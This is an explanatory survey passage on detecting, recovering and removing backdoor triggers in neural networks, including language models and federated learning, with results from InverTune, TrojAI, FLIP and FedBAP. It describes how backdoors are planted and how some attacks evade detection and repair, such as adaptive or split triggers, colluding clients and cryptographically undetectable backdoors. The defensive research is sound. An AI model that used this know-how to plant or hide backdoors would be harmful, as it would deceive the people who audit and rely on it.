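CLIP and similar models match pictures with any text description, so there is no short list of labels to try one by one. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, find the target first. They create one small distortion that makes the model misclassify pictures in general, then check which label becomes more common:

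$$y_t = \arg\max_y \big(P_{\text{distorted}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

A backdoor makes the model unusually easy to push towards the target class, so its errors are concentrated in that class. In a model whose target was "mushroom", the share of pictures classified as mushrooms rose by 97 percentage points. The only other notable increase was about two points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

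InverTune then searches for a mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse does, but with a different objective. The altered picture should match the target description while staying close to the original, both in appearance and in the model's internal representation. Across six attacks, the recovered triggers had an ASR between 76% and 91%. Sun and colleagues do not try to reproduce the attacker's trigger exactly, since they aim to activate the backdoor so that they can remove it.

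The method avoids a separate search for every label, but in tests it still chose the target from the 1,000 ImageNet class names. If the real target were missing from the list, the method would presumably return the closest description or nothing.

### What each search needs

| Method | Access to the model | Data | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | Clean pictures; the training set in the main tests | Full list, all searched |
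| ABS | Weights and neuron outputs | One clean picture per class | Full list |
| K-Arm | Weights | Fewer than 20 clean pictures per class | Full list, likeliest searched |
| CSO-LLM | Outputs and internal features | 50 clean texts | Full list of one-token answers |
| BadLLM-TG | Outputs, plus retraining for repair | The poisoned training set | Labels in the training set |
| InverTune | Weights | 50,000 clean pictures | List of possible descriptions |

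None of the methods that work without the training set can run with only query access to the model, but a federated server has the global model's weights even under secure aggregation. Clean data are harder for the server to obtain, for the same reasons that root data are. CSO-LLM also takes more computation than is apparent, because Li and colleagues first fine-tuned 20 copies of the suspect model and planted a known backdoor in ten of them to choose the layer and the value of $\lambda$.

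### Repair by unlearning

Once the defender has a trigger, the most direct repair is to teach the network to ignore it. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training pictures, pasted the recovered trigger on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on this set for one pass. A cat with a yellow square was labelled "cat", so training weakened the link between the square and "truck".

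The table compares this to unlearning with the attacker's actual trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have, and to further training on clean pictures alone. All figures are the ASR of the actual trigger, in per cent.

| Network | Before repair | Recovered trigger | Actual trigger | Clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 93.4 |
| Traffic signs | 97.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 95.7 |
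| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 95.1 |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Faces, square aimed at chosen neurons | 99.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Faces, watermark aimed at chosen neurons | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the first four networks, training on clean pictures alone hardly weakened the backdoor, so nearly all of the improvement came from the recovered trigger. It worked almost as well as the actual trigger, even for the 65 faces, where the recovered mask was less than a third of the planted trigger's size. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. In the last two networks, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, and ordinary training disrupted those backdoors with little help from the recovered trigger.

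Repairs based on newer methods show a similar benefit. Sun and colleagues retrained only the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. Against the strongest attack they tested on CLIP, this reduced the ASR from 98.4% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. When they used the general distortion instead of searching for the trigger, the ASR was still 54.3%.

Zhang and colleagues retrained their text classifiers on the original data plus copies with the generated triggers. Across 12 combinations of attack and dataset, this reduced the average ASR from 93.3% to 14.3%. Retraining harmed clean accuracy more when the trigger was a sentence structure. In that case, clean accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.6% to 70.3%, perhaps because rewriting a whole sentence can damage its meaning in a way that adding a word doesn't.

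Several triggers for one target label require several repairs. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target traffic sign. One round of search and repair found and removed only one of them, but three rounds brought the ASR of all nine below 5%. Unlearning one square evidently weakened others of the same shape and colour. Colluders who chose nine unrelated patterns might force the defender into more rounds.

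If the backdoors have different target labels, the defender can skip the outlier test and unlearn the recovered pattern for every class. Wang and colleagues did this with a network that had a backdoor for each of its 43 traffic signs, and the average attack success rate fell to 2.8%.

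## When trigger recovery fails or returns a different trigger

Suppose a search of the global model returns a patch of grey speckles in the bottom-left corner. The speckles make the model classify 97% of other pictures as "truck", and the mask is far smaller than the masks for the other nine classes. The defender correctly concludes that the model has a backdoor with the target label "truck", and now has a pattern that activates it. But the attacker's actual trigger is a yellow square in the top-right corner, which the defender has not found.

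### Three goals that papers often merge

A defender who searches for a trigger may want any of these:

- **detection**, which means deciding whether the model contains a backdoor, and usually also finding the target label;
- **functional recovery**, which means finding any pattern that activates the backdoor;
- **exact recovery**, which means finding the pattern the attacker planted.

The search that returned the speckles achieved detection and functional recovery but not exact recovery.

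Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, define functional recovery precisely. Let $T_z(x)$ be the picture $x$ with candidate pattern $z$ applied, $f$ the model and $t$ the target label. The candidate's attack success rate (ASR) is

$$g(z) = \Pr\big[f(T_z(X)) = t\big]$$

where $X$ is a random picture from any class except $t$. The search succeeds if it returns a candidate with $g(z) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold such as 0.9. The speckles pass because 0.97 is above 0.9.

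A server only needs to detect a backdoor to decide whether to withdraw a model. To make training examples for unlearning, it needs any pattern that activates the backdoor. Exact recovery matters if the server wants to block triggered pictures or search old inputs for past attacks, because a filter for grey speckles would miss the yellow square. If colluders split the trigger, exact recovery means finding several partial triggers.

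A method can also detect a backdoor without recovering any usable trigger, as PICCOLO did in the film review tests.

### What the TrojAI programme tested

The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways of detecting backdoors in finished models. Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on networks from the programme's early rounds. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), describes the tests and the results.

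For each round, the evaluators trained many clean and backdoored models, released some to the research teams and kept the rest secret. The teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on the secret models without internet access or help from the teams. Each detector had to return the probability that a given model contained a backdoor.

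The evaluators scored detectors by AUC and cross entropy. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of being backdoored than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cross entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69.

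Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion methods performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. Their table lists results from up to three teams in each of 17 rounds, grouped by task.

| Task | Rounds | Best AUC in each round | Lowest AUC listed | Cross entropy of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.30 to 6.19 |
| Text processing | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.26 to 0.79 |
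| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.17 and 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 and 0.11 |
| Malware and network traffic | 2 | 0.99 and 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 and 0.65 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 and 0.32 |

The best methods usually ranked backdoored models above clean ones, but their probabilities were less reliable. One image entry had an AUC of 0.71 and a cross entropy of 6.19, so it must have assigned very high probabilities to some wrong answers. The standard for "acceptable" was also loose, since the only entry in the network traffic round had a cross entropy of 0.65, barely better than predicting 50% every time. The list covers rounds where inversion worked, so it gives little evidence of how badly the methods did elsewhere.

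These scores measure detection only, and some of the listed methods don't recover a trigger. For reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error in a simple game, Reese and colleagues describe a detector that measures how sensitive the model's choices are to each part of its input. In the language model round, one of the two perfect scores came from BAIT, which searches for the text the attacker wants the model to produce. This works because a backdoored model tends to complete that text once given the first word, even without the trigger.

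The detectors may also depend on the backdoor being strong. In the language model round, every trigger in the official test worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams had a perfect AUC. When the evaluators tried these four detectors on models with weaker triggers, the worst did little better than guessing. But in a question-answering round, weaker triggers lowered the AUC of most submissions only slightly. Backdoor strength matters for federated learning because many of the backdoors that Lian and colleagues planted had success rates well below 95%.

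### Where inversion struggles

Reese and colleagues describe several limits of inversion. It often takes a lot of computation and careful tuning. It assumes that the trigger is consistent and produces a small change in the network's internal features. It can also work poorly when several triggers share a target label, as in a split-trigger attack, or when a trigger resembles ordinary features of the data.

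Searching for a trigger can take a lot of computing time in object detection models, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture and label each one. The search has to cover many combinations of objects, boxes and labels. One round allowed ten minutes per model, but existing methods such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average, or 300 times the limit. A team in the programme designed ODSCAN for this task. It drops unpromising boxes and labels early and needed only a few hundred seconds.

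Ordinary features cause false alarms because clean models sometimes learn shortcuts. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields may rely on the grass to recognize cows. An inversion method can find a pattern that exploits such a shortcut, and the pattern may work well as a trigger even though nobody planted it.

The evaluators estimated how often clean models look backdoored by taking each team's best detector and counting the clean models that at least half of the teams got wrong. Over the first 12 rounds, they found 126 among 1,730, or about 7%, with the share ranging from 1% to 14% between rounds. The misclassified models often had more adversarial training, or training on pictures altered to mislead the model. In one text round, half of them had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round, and the detectors included methods other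 than inversion, so the counts don't show how many of these models had exploitable shortcuts.

One team did examine what its recovered triggers looked like, by entering a 2024 competition in which 100 people saw each recovered trigger and chose what it showed from eight options. The team's method, FEUD, searched for a pattern, generated a text description of it, and used an image generator to make the pattern clearer. For a trigger that was a picture of a clownfish, 92% of people chose correctly. For one that gave pictures the texture of elephant skin, only 5% did, although that trigger had an ASR of 100%. Across the four texture triggers that the team reported, people were right 12.5% of the time on average, the same rate as random guessing.

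### Other patterns that activate the same backdoor

In the previous section, unlearning a recovered trigger reduced the ASR of the planted trigger to a few per cent. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) looked for other patterns that might still work on the repaired network.

They first ran clean pictures through a backdoored network, then the same pictures with the planted trigger, and recorded the network's internal features. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $d$ that shows how the trigger shifts the features. They then altered new pictures, without the trigger, in small steps that increase

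$$J(x) = -\ell\big(t, f(x)\big) + \beta\,\phi(x)\cdot d$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss for the target label $t$, and $\phi(x)$ contains the features of the altered picture. The first term rewards the target label, and the second rewards shifting the features in the same direction as the planted trigger does. No pixel could change by more than about an eighth of the brightness range.

To check that $d$ captured the backdoor, Abad and colleagues shifted the features of 100 pictures directly along $d$. With no shift, the average probability of the target label was 7%. It rose to about 90% when the features moved 60% as far as the planted trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% when they moved the full distance.

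The altered pictures received the target label 63% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset, network and planted trigger. Alterations still worked after repair. One repair method reduced the planted trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 8% to 21%, but new alterations succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. Another reduced that ASR to 7% to 10%, but the alterations succeeded 63% to 85% of the time.

The researchers also gave the defender the exact trigger to unlearn. For most types of trigger, the ASR then fell close to chance, but many alterations made before the repair still worked, and a new search found more. Unlearning the alterations instead was even less effective. For three of the four types of trigger on CIFAR-10, the alterations still worked more than 95% of the time after the network had trained on them with correct labels.

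This is weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than it may appear. Each alteration is made for one picture, so the attacker can't print a single pattern on a sticker and reuse it. The search also used the planted trigger to estimate $d$, which a defender looking for an unknown trigger couldn't do. Small, tailored changes can also push a network without a backdoor towards a chosen label. Abad and colleagues confirmed that the planted trigger had no effect on clean networks, but that doesn't show how often their tailored search would succeed on them. A repaired network is worse than a clean one only if the search succeeds more often on the repaired one.

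Even so, the experiments reveal a gap in how researchers judge repairs. Like most tests of unlearning, those by Wang and colleagues measured the ASR of the attacker's own trigger. A low ASR shows that this trigger no longer works, but the network may still have other responses that training on the trigger created.

The experiments also cast doubt on InverTune's shortcut for finding the target label, which is to distort pictures to cause errors and check which label becomes more common. When Abad and colleagues altered pictures to cause any error, the target was among the labels the network chose least. Both results may be right, because the tests used different kinds of model and InverTune applies the same distortion to every picture, while Abad and colleagues altered each picture separately.

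### Whether the recovered trigger has to be exact

A rough trigger is often good enough for repair. In tests by Wang and colleagues, unlearning worked even with a mask less than a third of the planted trigger's size. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Isolate Trigger* that if the defender knows the target label, unlearning can bring the ASR below 30% even with randomly generated images in place of the trigger.

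They still argue for exact recovery, because an imprecise search may return natural features of the target class instead of a trigger. In face recognition, the easiest way to make a network classify a picture as Hugh Jackman may be to draw his features over it. Neural Cleanse tended to do this in their tests, and in the ABS tests it returned something like a wing for "airplane". Some attackers also design backdoors to resist trigger inversion.

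Isolate Trigger tries to avoid natural features in two ways. It searches for changes that lead away from the picture's true class, rather than towards each possible target label, and records which label the network gives next. This keeps the target person's features out of the search and avoids having to search every class separately. The method then trains a second network on a small set of clean data and compares how strongly the two networks respond to changes at each position in the picture. It limits the final search to positions where the suspect network's response suggests a trigger.

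The table shows some of the results. Pixel difference measures how far the recovered pattern is from the planted one. The next two columns give the percentage of pictures misclassified when the pattern recovered by each method is added. The last column gives the planted trigger's ASR, in per cent, after unlearning the pattern that Isolate Trigger recovered.

| Dataset and trigger | Pixel difference, Isolate Trigger | Misclassified, Isolate Trigger | Misclassified, Neural Cleanse | ASR after repair |
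|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, square | 0.005 | 99 | 81 | 0.10 |
| Digits, stripes over the whole picture | 0.229 | 99 | 30 | 2.17 |
| Digits, several triggers | 0.003 | 99 | 69 | 0.04 |
| Traffic signs, square | 0.022 | 94 | 71 | 0.13 |
| Traffic signs, stripes over the whole picture | 0.290 | 82 | 8 | 2.60 |
| Faces, coloured square | 0.071 | 99 | 99 | 0.22 |
| Faces, smile | not applicable | 99 | 99 | 1.78 |

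In the rows for faces, high success and detection rates could mislead a defender into trusting the wrong pattern. The patterns from Neural Cleanse caused errors on 99% of pictures, even though they tended to show facial features instead of the trigger. When the trigger was the coloured square, Neural Cleanse also detected 95% of the backdoored classes.

Sun and colleagues conclude that recovering the trigger more exactly leads to better repair. Their figures fit this conclusion, but they come from only a few attacks, and the two striped triggers account for most of the pattern. Stripes that cover a whole picture may be harder to recover and to unlearn, however accurate the search is. The differences are also small in practice, since even the worst repair left an ASR of 2.6%.

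A better test is to repair the same network once with the recovered trigger and once with the actual one. When Wang and colleagues did this, repair with the actual trigger worked somewhat better on faces but almost the same on digits and traffic signs, so exact recovery seems to help repair a little on harder tasks. The stronger reason to recover the exact trigger is that the defender can then recognise the attacker's inputs and tell a planted trigger from a natural feature.

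### How many predictions a search needs

Most inversion methods use the network's weights, but a customer or outside auditor may only be able to submit pictures and see the predicted labels. Hwang and Seok (October 2026) ask how many predictions such a person needs to find a working trigger, assuming unlimited computation between predictions.

In their model, the defender knows the target label, a list of candidate triggers and a family of $H$ possible networks, but not which of these networks it faces. In each query, the defender applies one candidate to a fixed picture and sees the predicted label. It can use earlier answers to choose the next query. The query budget is the smallest number of queries that is enough for every network in the family.

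Hwang and Seok show that two problems can differ in difficulty even when every candidate has the same ASR on every corresponding network and each query returns each label equally often across the family. Their examples are two families, called FAST and SLOW, that meet both conditions.

With $H = 24$, each family has 16 core networks and eight others, and each network has its own working trigger. In FAST, a well-chosen query returns label 1 for half of the core networks and label 2 for the other half. Each further query halves the remaining possibilities, so four queries narrow the 16 core networks to one.

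In SLOW, the same kind of query returns label 1 for only one network in a group of eight, and label 2 for the other seven. A second group of eight has the labels reversed, so each label still appears eight times among the 16. But an unlucky defender now rules out only one network in the first group per query, which takes seven queries.

For $H = 3 \cdot 2^{n-1}$ with $n \ge 3$, the exact budgets are

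$$Q_{\text{FAST}} = \log_2\!\left(\tfrac{2H}{3}\right), \qquad Q_{\text{SLOW}} = \tfrac{H}{3} - 1, \qquad Q_{\text{binary}} = H - 1$$

The last applies to both families when the defender learns only whether the answer was the target label. In that case, a failed query rules out only one network.

| Possible networks | FAST | SLOW | Either family, target or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
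| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 3,072 | 11 | 1,023 | 3,071 |

Accepting some failures barely helps. With 3,072 networks and a 10% chance of failure, SLOW still needs at least 921 queries.

Hwang and Seok also trained real CIFAR-10 networks to behave as described in the first three rows. All 6,048 responses they checked matched the design, and each network's own trigger had an ASR above 99.9%, so the budgets apply exactly to those networks. The families are still artificial, because Hwang and Seok chose the response to every candidate. The result shows that a high ASR doesn't guarantee an easy search, but it doesn't show that searches on ordinary backdoored networks are usually as slow as SLOW.

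Every label the model returns is worth using. If a candidate trigger makes the model label a cat as a "ship" instead of a "truck", the wrong label may still narrow the search.

The paper also gives an upper bound for a simpler method, which draws candidates at random and tests each on fresh pictures. Let $\rho$ be the share of candidates that work, $\eta$ the smallest gap between any candidate's ASR and the threshold, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. It is enough to draw $L$ candidates and test each on $r$ pictures, where

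$$L \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\rho} \quad\text{and}\quad r \ge \frac{\ln(4L/\delta)}{2\eta^2}$$

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, the gap is 0.1 and the defender accepts a 5% chance of failure. The method then needs 3,689 candidates and 630 pictures for each, or about 2.3 million predictions. If one candidate in 100 works, it needs only about 190,000. A backdoor that responds to many patterns is therefore easier to find by random search, though it may be harder to remove.

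These query limits don't apply to a federated server, which has the global model's weights and can run the model any number of times. They would matter to someone checking the finished model through a service that returns only labels.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Access to the weights doesn't guarantee detection either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

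If secure digital signatures exist, a company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a customer who can only query it cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help the customer make new ones.

The stronger result holds even if the customer has the full network and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for only two kinds of model. The first is random Fourier features, a method that fits a simple classifier to randomly generated features. The proof for this method assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The second is a network with one hidden layer of random features. The proof for this network assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard, an assumption related to the difficulty of finding a group of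 points, all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph.

If these assumptions hold, no efficient inversion method can detect every possible backdoor. The theorems don't imply that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data probably are detectable. The theorems also don't directly cover a federated global model, because their attacker controls the whole training process. A malicious client in federated learning controls only its own part, and the server averages its update with others.

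*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows why poisoned data give an attacker less power. Kaneko considers a more demanding form of recovery, in which the defender has to reconstruct the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. A rule such as "the text is in a biblical style" covers an endless number of inputs, so the defender could never block them all one by one.

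An attacker who uses only poisoned data teaches the model the trigger rule through labelled examples. A defender with equally many examples, labelled as triggered or not, can use the same training procedure to train a model on the same rule. If the attacker's procedure reliably produces at most 5% errors on triggered inputs and 5% on others, so does the defender's. The attacker therefore can't use poisoned data to teach a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

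Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together with the number of examples when the rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at the level of guessing when the rule was based on a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

The argument requires examples of triggered inputs, and a federated server rarely has even one unless someone has caught an attack in progress. It also requires that the secret rule influence training only through the labels, which isn't true when a malicious client edits its update directly. Finally, the training examples must resemble the inputs used in the attack. This condition seems to fail when colluding clients train on pieces of a trigger and attack with the whole trigger.

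## Recovering triggers on the clients to harden the shared model

A federated server can search its global model for triggers, but most search methods need clean pictures. To find a pattern that makes the model label other pictures "truck", the defender has to test candidate patterns on pictures of cats, ships and every other class. The server may have no such pictures, and repairing the model afterwards takes even more of them.

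In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on finished federated models. On traffic signs, the method reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.1% to 8.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 96.2% to 37.3%. When Wang and colleagues repaired centrally trained networks with 10% of the training images, accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. A shortage of clean data may explain part of the difference.

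The clients together have plenty of pictures, so they could run the search instead, but each client may lack whole classes. A haulage firm with only pictures of trucks can't test a pattern that turns other pictures into "truck". A vet can test the pattern on cats and dogs but not on ships. If a client has only two of ten digits, as most did in McMahan and colleagues' experiments, it can search only 18 of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, and it has pictures of both classes for only two of those 18.

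### How FLIP works

In FLIP, the 2022 method by Zhang and colleagues, each honest client searches with whatever classes it has, and ordinary averaging combines the results:

1. A client receives the global model. The first time it takes part, it runs a quick search for each possible target label, looking for one pattern that turns its pictures of all other classes into that label.
2. It uses these searches to choose promising pairs of classes, such as "cat" and "truck".
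3. For each chosen pair, it searches for a small pattern that turns pictures of one class into the other, using a mask and pattern as in Neural Cleanse.
4. It stamps the recovered patterns on its own pictures, keeps the correct labels, and trains on both the stamped and the ordinary pictures.
5. The server averages all the updates as usual, including those from malicious clients.
6. When the model is in use, it gives no answer if its highest class probability is below a threshold.

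The client saves time by running one quick search per class instead of one per ordered pair of classes. During each search, it records how much the loss changes for each source class and uses this to estimate the distance between the classes, meaning the size of the mask needed to turn one into the other. It prioritizes pairs with large distances, which Zhang and colleagues expect to benefit most from hardening, and stores the distances for later rounds.

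A pair with a backdoor can probably still rank highly under this choice, even though a planted trigger makes the distance to its target label small. This is because the first estimates come from changes in the loss rather than mask sizes, and a working trigger takes the loss from high to nearly zero.

If the client has more than five pictures of each class in a pair, it searches for triggers in both directions at once. If it has cats but no trucks, it searches only for a pattern that makes the model classify cats as trucks. This one-sided search is enough to train against a trigger whose target is "truck", so a client can help protect against triggers whose target class is missing from its own data.

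Malicious clients train the model to label a cat with a yellow square "truck", while honest clients train it to label a cat with a similar pattern "cat". After averaging, the model may still lean towards "truck", but with less confidence. The confidence threshold then turns some of the remaining wrong answers into refusals, which stop the attacker from getting "truck" but still leave the user without the correct label.

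FLIP doesn't identify any malicious client. The recovered patterns stay with the clients that found them, and the server treats all updates alike. Malicious clients therefore stay in training, so the honest clients have to keep hardening the model. But the server needs only the combined update, so FLIP should work under secure aggregation.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the recovered trigger is close enough to the true one, hardening cannot reduce the loss for the attacker's label on triggered inputs. A higher loss means a weaker backdoor.

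The proof starts with the scores that the model gives each class before converting them to probabilities. Let $v_c$ be the amount by which hardening changes the score of class $c$ on a triggered input, and let $t$ be the target label. The change in loss, $\ell' - \ell$, then satisfies

$$\min_c v_c - v_t \;\le\; \ell' - \ell \;\le\; \max_c v_c - v_t$$

Suppose there are three classes, and hardening changes the scores by -2 for "truck", +1 for "cat" and -0.5 for "ship". The change in loss then lies between $-2-(-2)=0$ and $1-(-2)=3$, so the loss cannot fall. If the score for "ship" had instead fallen by 3, the lower limit would be $-3-(-2)=-1$, and the loss might fall.

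The theorem gives a maximum error $\alpha$ for each pixel of the recovered trigger. If every pixel is within this error, the lower limits for all the triggered inputs add up to at least zero. But each lower limit is at most zero, because the smallest change among the classes cannot be larger than the change for "truck". The sum can therefore reach zero only if hardening reduces the score for "truck" at least as much as every other score on every triggered input. This condition is demanding and guarantees only that the loss doesn't fall, not that it rises enough to stop the attack. A defender also can't check the condition without knowing the true trigger.

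The proof covers a model with one linear layer, trained by one benign client and one malicious client. When Zhang and colleagues tested this setting on MNIST, FLIP reduced the attack success rate from about 64% to 5%, whether the attacker poisoned once or continuously. Clean accuracy fell by two to four percentage points. The evidence for deeper networks and more clients is experimental.

### How well FLIP works

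The main experiments used 100 clients with non-IID data ($\alpha = 0.5$ in the Dirichlet distribution). Ten clients took part in each round, four of them malicious. In the continuous attack, the attackers poisoned every round after the global model had converged.

Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then ASR, both in per cent. RFA is the median-like aggregation rule also compared with FedGT. The last two rows each show FLIP with one of its two main parts removed.

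| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 / 100.0 | 80.4 / 100.0 | 77.8 / 84.7 |
| RFA | 98.5 / 100.0 | 85.7 / 100.0 | 79.4 / 63.1 |
| FoolsGold | 97.9 / 100.0 | 80.6 / 100.0 | 74.6 / 78.3 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 / 20.6 | 74.6 / 35.4 | 74.9 / 68.7 |
| Krum | 97.6 / 0.1 | 73.2 / 20.0 | 40.3 / 18.8 |
| FLIP | 96.6 / 1.9 | 73.0 / 17.7 | 71.3 / 22.9 |
| FLIP, no threshold | 97.2 / 22.4 | 78.8 / 30.7 | 75.3 / 52.5 |
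| FLIP, no hardening | 96.9 / 51.8 | 79.7 / 98.5 | 72.9 / 83.1 |

Most existing defences fail against the continuous attack, although Zhang and colleagues write that all of them do. Krum is an exception, since it did slightly better than FLIP on MNIST and about as well on Fashion-MNIST. FLIP was clearly better than Krum only on CIFAR-10, where Krum's ASR was four points lower but its clean accuracy was only 40.3%.

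FLIP needs both hardening and the confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10, the threshold alone hardly affected the attack, and hardening alone still left an ASR of 52.5%. The threshold helps only once hardening has made the model less confident about triggered images. The threshold also causes much of the accuracy loss, because it rejects some clean images too. On MNIST, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced ASR only from 1.9% to 0.9%, while accuracy fell from 96.6% to 88.9%.

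FLIP had less of an advantage when each attacker poisoned only one round. It reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 80.5% to 7.8%, but several simpler defences did at least as well, including RFA at 6.1%.

Zhang and colleagues used this easier attack to test whether the recovered trigger matters. Hardening with randomly shaped patterns left ASR at about 81%, while using the attacker's actual trigger reduced it to 2.6%. The actual trigger also preserved more clean accuracy, at 77.0% compared with 73.4% for FLIP. Random patterns were ineffective here, unlike the random images in *Isolate Trigger*.

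The search method seems to matter less. Replacing FLIP's own search with ABS left ASR almost unchanged at 22.4% under the continuous CIFAR-10 attack, with clean accuracy at 74.9%. FLIP also kept ASR below 19% on all three datasets against attackers who knew about it and ran the same search themselves. However, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 60.1%, so such attackers could still damage the model.

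FLIP still worked on MNIST when the clients' data were very skewed. ASR was 0.3% at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 2.0% at $\alpha = 2$, where their data are much more alike. But these tests used the easier attack, which most of the other defences also stopped on MNIST, so they don't show whether clients with missing classes can protect a model under continuous poisoning.

It is also unclear how the four attackers divided their work. Zhang and colleagues remark that a "local trigger" can be too small for the global model to recognise, which suggests that each attacker trained on one piece of the trigger, as in DBA. The researchers tested only patch triggers and left other kinds to future work.

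### A shared mask

In FLIP, each client trains on the results of its own trigger search, so a pattern that works only on cats and dogs can still enter the vet's training. *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the clients' searches before hardening begins.

At a chosen round, every client searches for a mask and pattern for each target label and keeps the smallest mask that works on at least 90% of its pictures. The server averages these masks and keeps the pixels with an average of at least 0.5. If the masks from seven of ten clients fully cover a pixel inside the yellow square, its average is at least 0.7, so the server keeps it. A pixel that only the haulage firm's mask covers averages at most 0.1, so the server drops it. Averaging should remove many patterns that reflect one client's unusual data.

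Each client fills the shared mask with a pattern that changes the model's internal features as much as possible, without trying to recover the trigger's colours. It then trains the model on pictures stamped with this pattern and labelled correctly. As the model learns to ignore the pattern, the loss on these pictures falls and the training has less effect. The clients therefore report this loss to the server, which uses it to adjust how heavily they weight the stamped pictures.

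Yan and colleagues compared FedBAP with FLIP using 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and sampled ten clients at random per round. The data were only mildly non-IID ($\alpha = 0.9$). The table gives the average and then the highest ASR over the last 20 rounds, in per cent. The adaptive attack, A3FL, adjusts its trigger to survive unlearning.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | FLIP | FedBAP |
|---|---|---|---|
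| CIFAR-10, fixed patch | 97.9 / 99.4 | 4.4 / 15.8 | 1.6 / 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, attack on selected layers | 91.3 / 94.0 | 8.6 / 36.9 | 2.3 / 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive trigger | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 2.4 / 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, fixed patch | 98.5 / 99.5 | 5.9 / 82.5 | 0.6 / 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive trigger | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 2.6 / 4.5 |

FLIP worked well on average against the fixed patch, but on CIFAR-100, ASR reached 82.5% in one round while averaging only about 2% in the other 19. A server that stopped training in that round would have deployed a model with a working backdoor. Such peaks might occur when the server samples several malicious clients at once.

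FLIP failed completely against the adaptive trigger on both datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, with 30% of clients malicious, the average ASR under FLIP was 15.4% for this attack and 100% for a stealthy attack by colluding clients. FedBAP kept the average below 1% in both cases. Yan and colleagues developed FedBAP, so an independent comparison would be useful.

FedBAP also had higher clean accuracy than undefended training (90.0% versus 85.8% on CIFAR-10 with the fixed patch). Yan and colleagues attribute this to more robust features. It could also be due to extra training, because in each round their clients made ten passes over stamped pictures in addition to the usual two over ordinary ones.

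With the full FedBAP method, the attack success rate was 1.6%. It rose to 2.3% when the colours inside the shared mask were random, and to 97.3% without the adjustable weighting. The position of the pattern and the strength of the training therefore seem to matter much more than the pattern's colours.

The strength can be hard to choose. When 40% of clients were malicious and used the adaptive trigger, the backdoor tended to return if the step size for increasing the weighting was below 3. At 4, clean accuracy fell noticeably. Yan and colleagues used 1 in most tests but raised it to 3 for this attack when they varied the share of malicious clients. The operator of a real server wouldn't know which attack they faced.

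The shared mask also gives colluding clients a new target. If 40% of clients sent empty masks, a pixel would reach an average of 0.5 only if at least five in six honest clients covered it fully. The experiments don't include false masks.

A split trigger could cause the same problem without any false reports. Suppose the trigger has a piece in each corner of the picture and any one piece works alone. Each client keeps its smallest working mask, which might cover only one corner. If each corner were covered by a quarter of the clients' masks, no pixel's average would exceed 0.25, and the shared mask would be empty.

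No published test of FLIP or FedBAP uses this corner layout, but Lian and colleagues found that it made repair with Neural Cleanse harder. After the repair, backdoors trained on separate corner pieces had an ASR 23 points higher than those trained on the full trigger. This suggests that clients that use similar searches might also leave part of a split backdoor in place.

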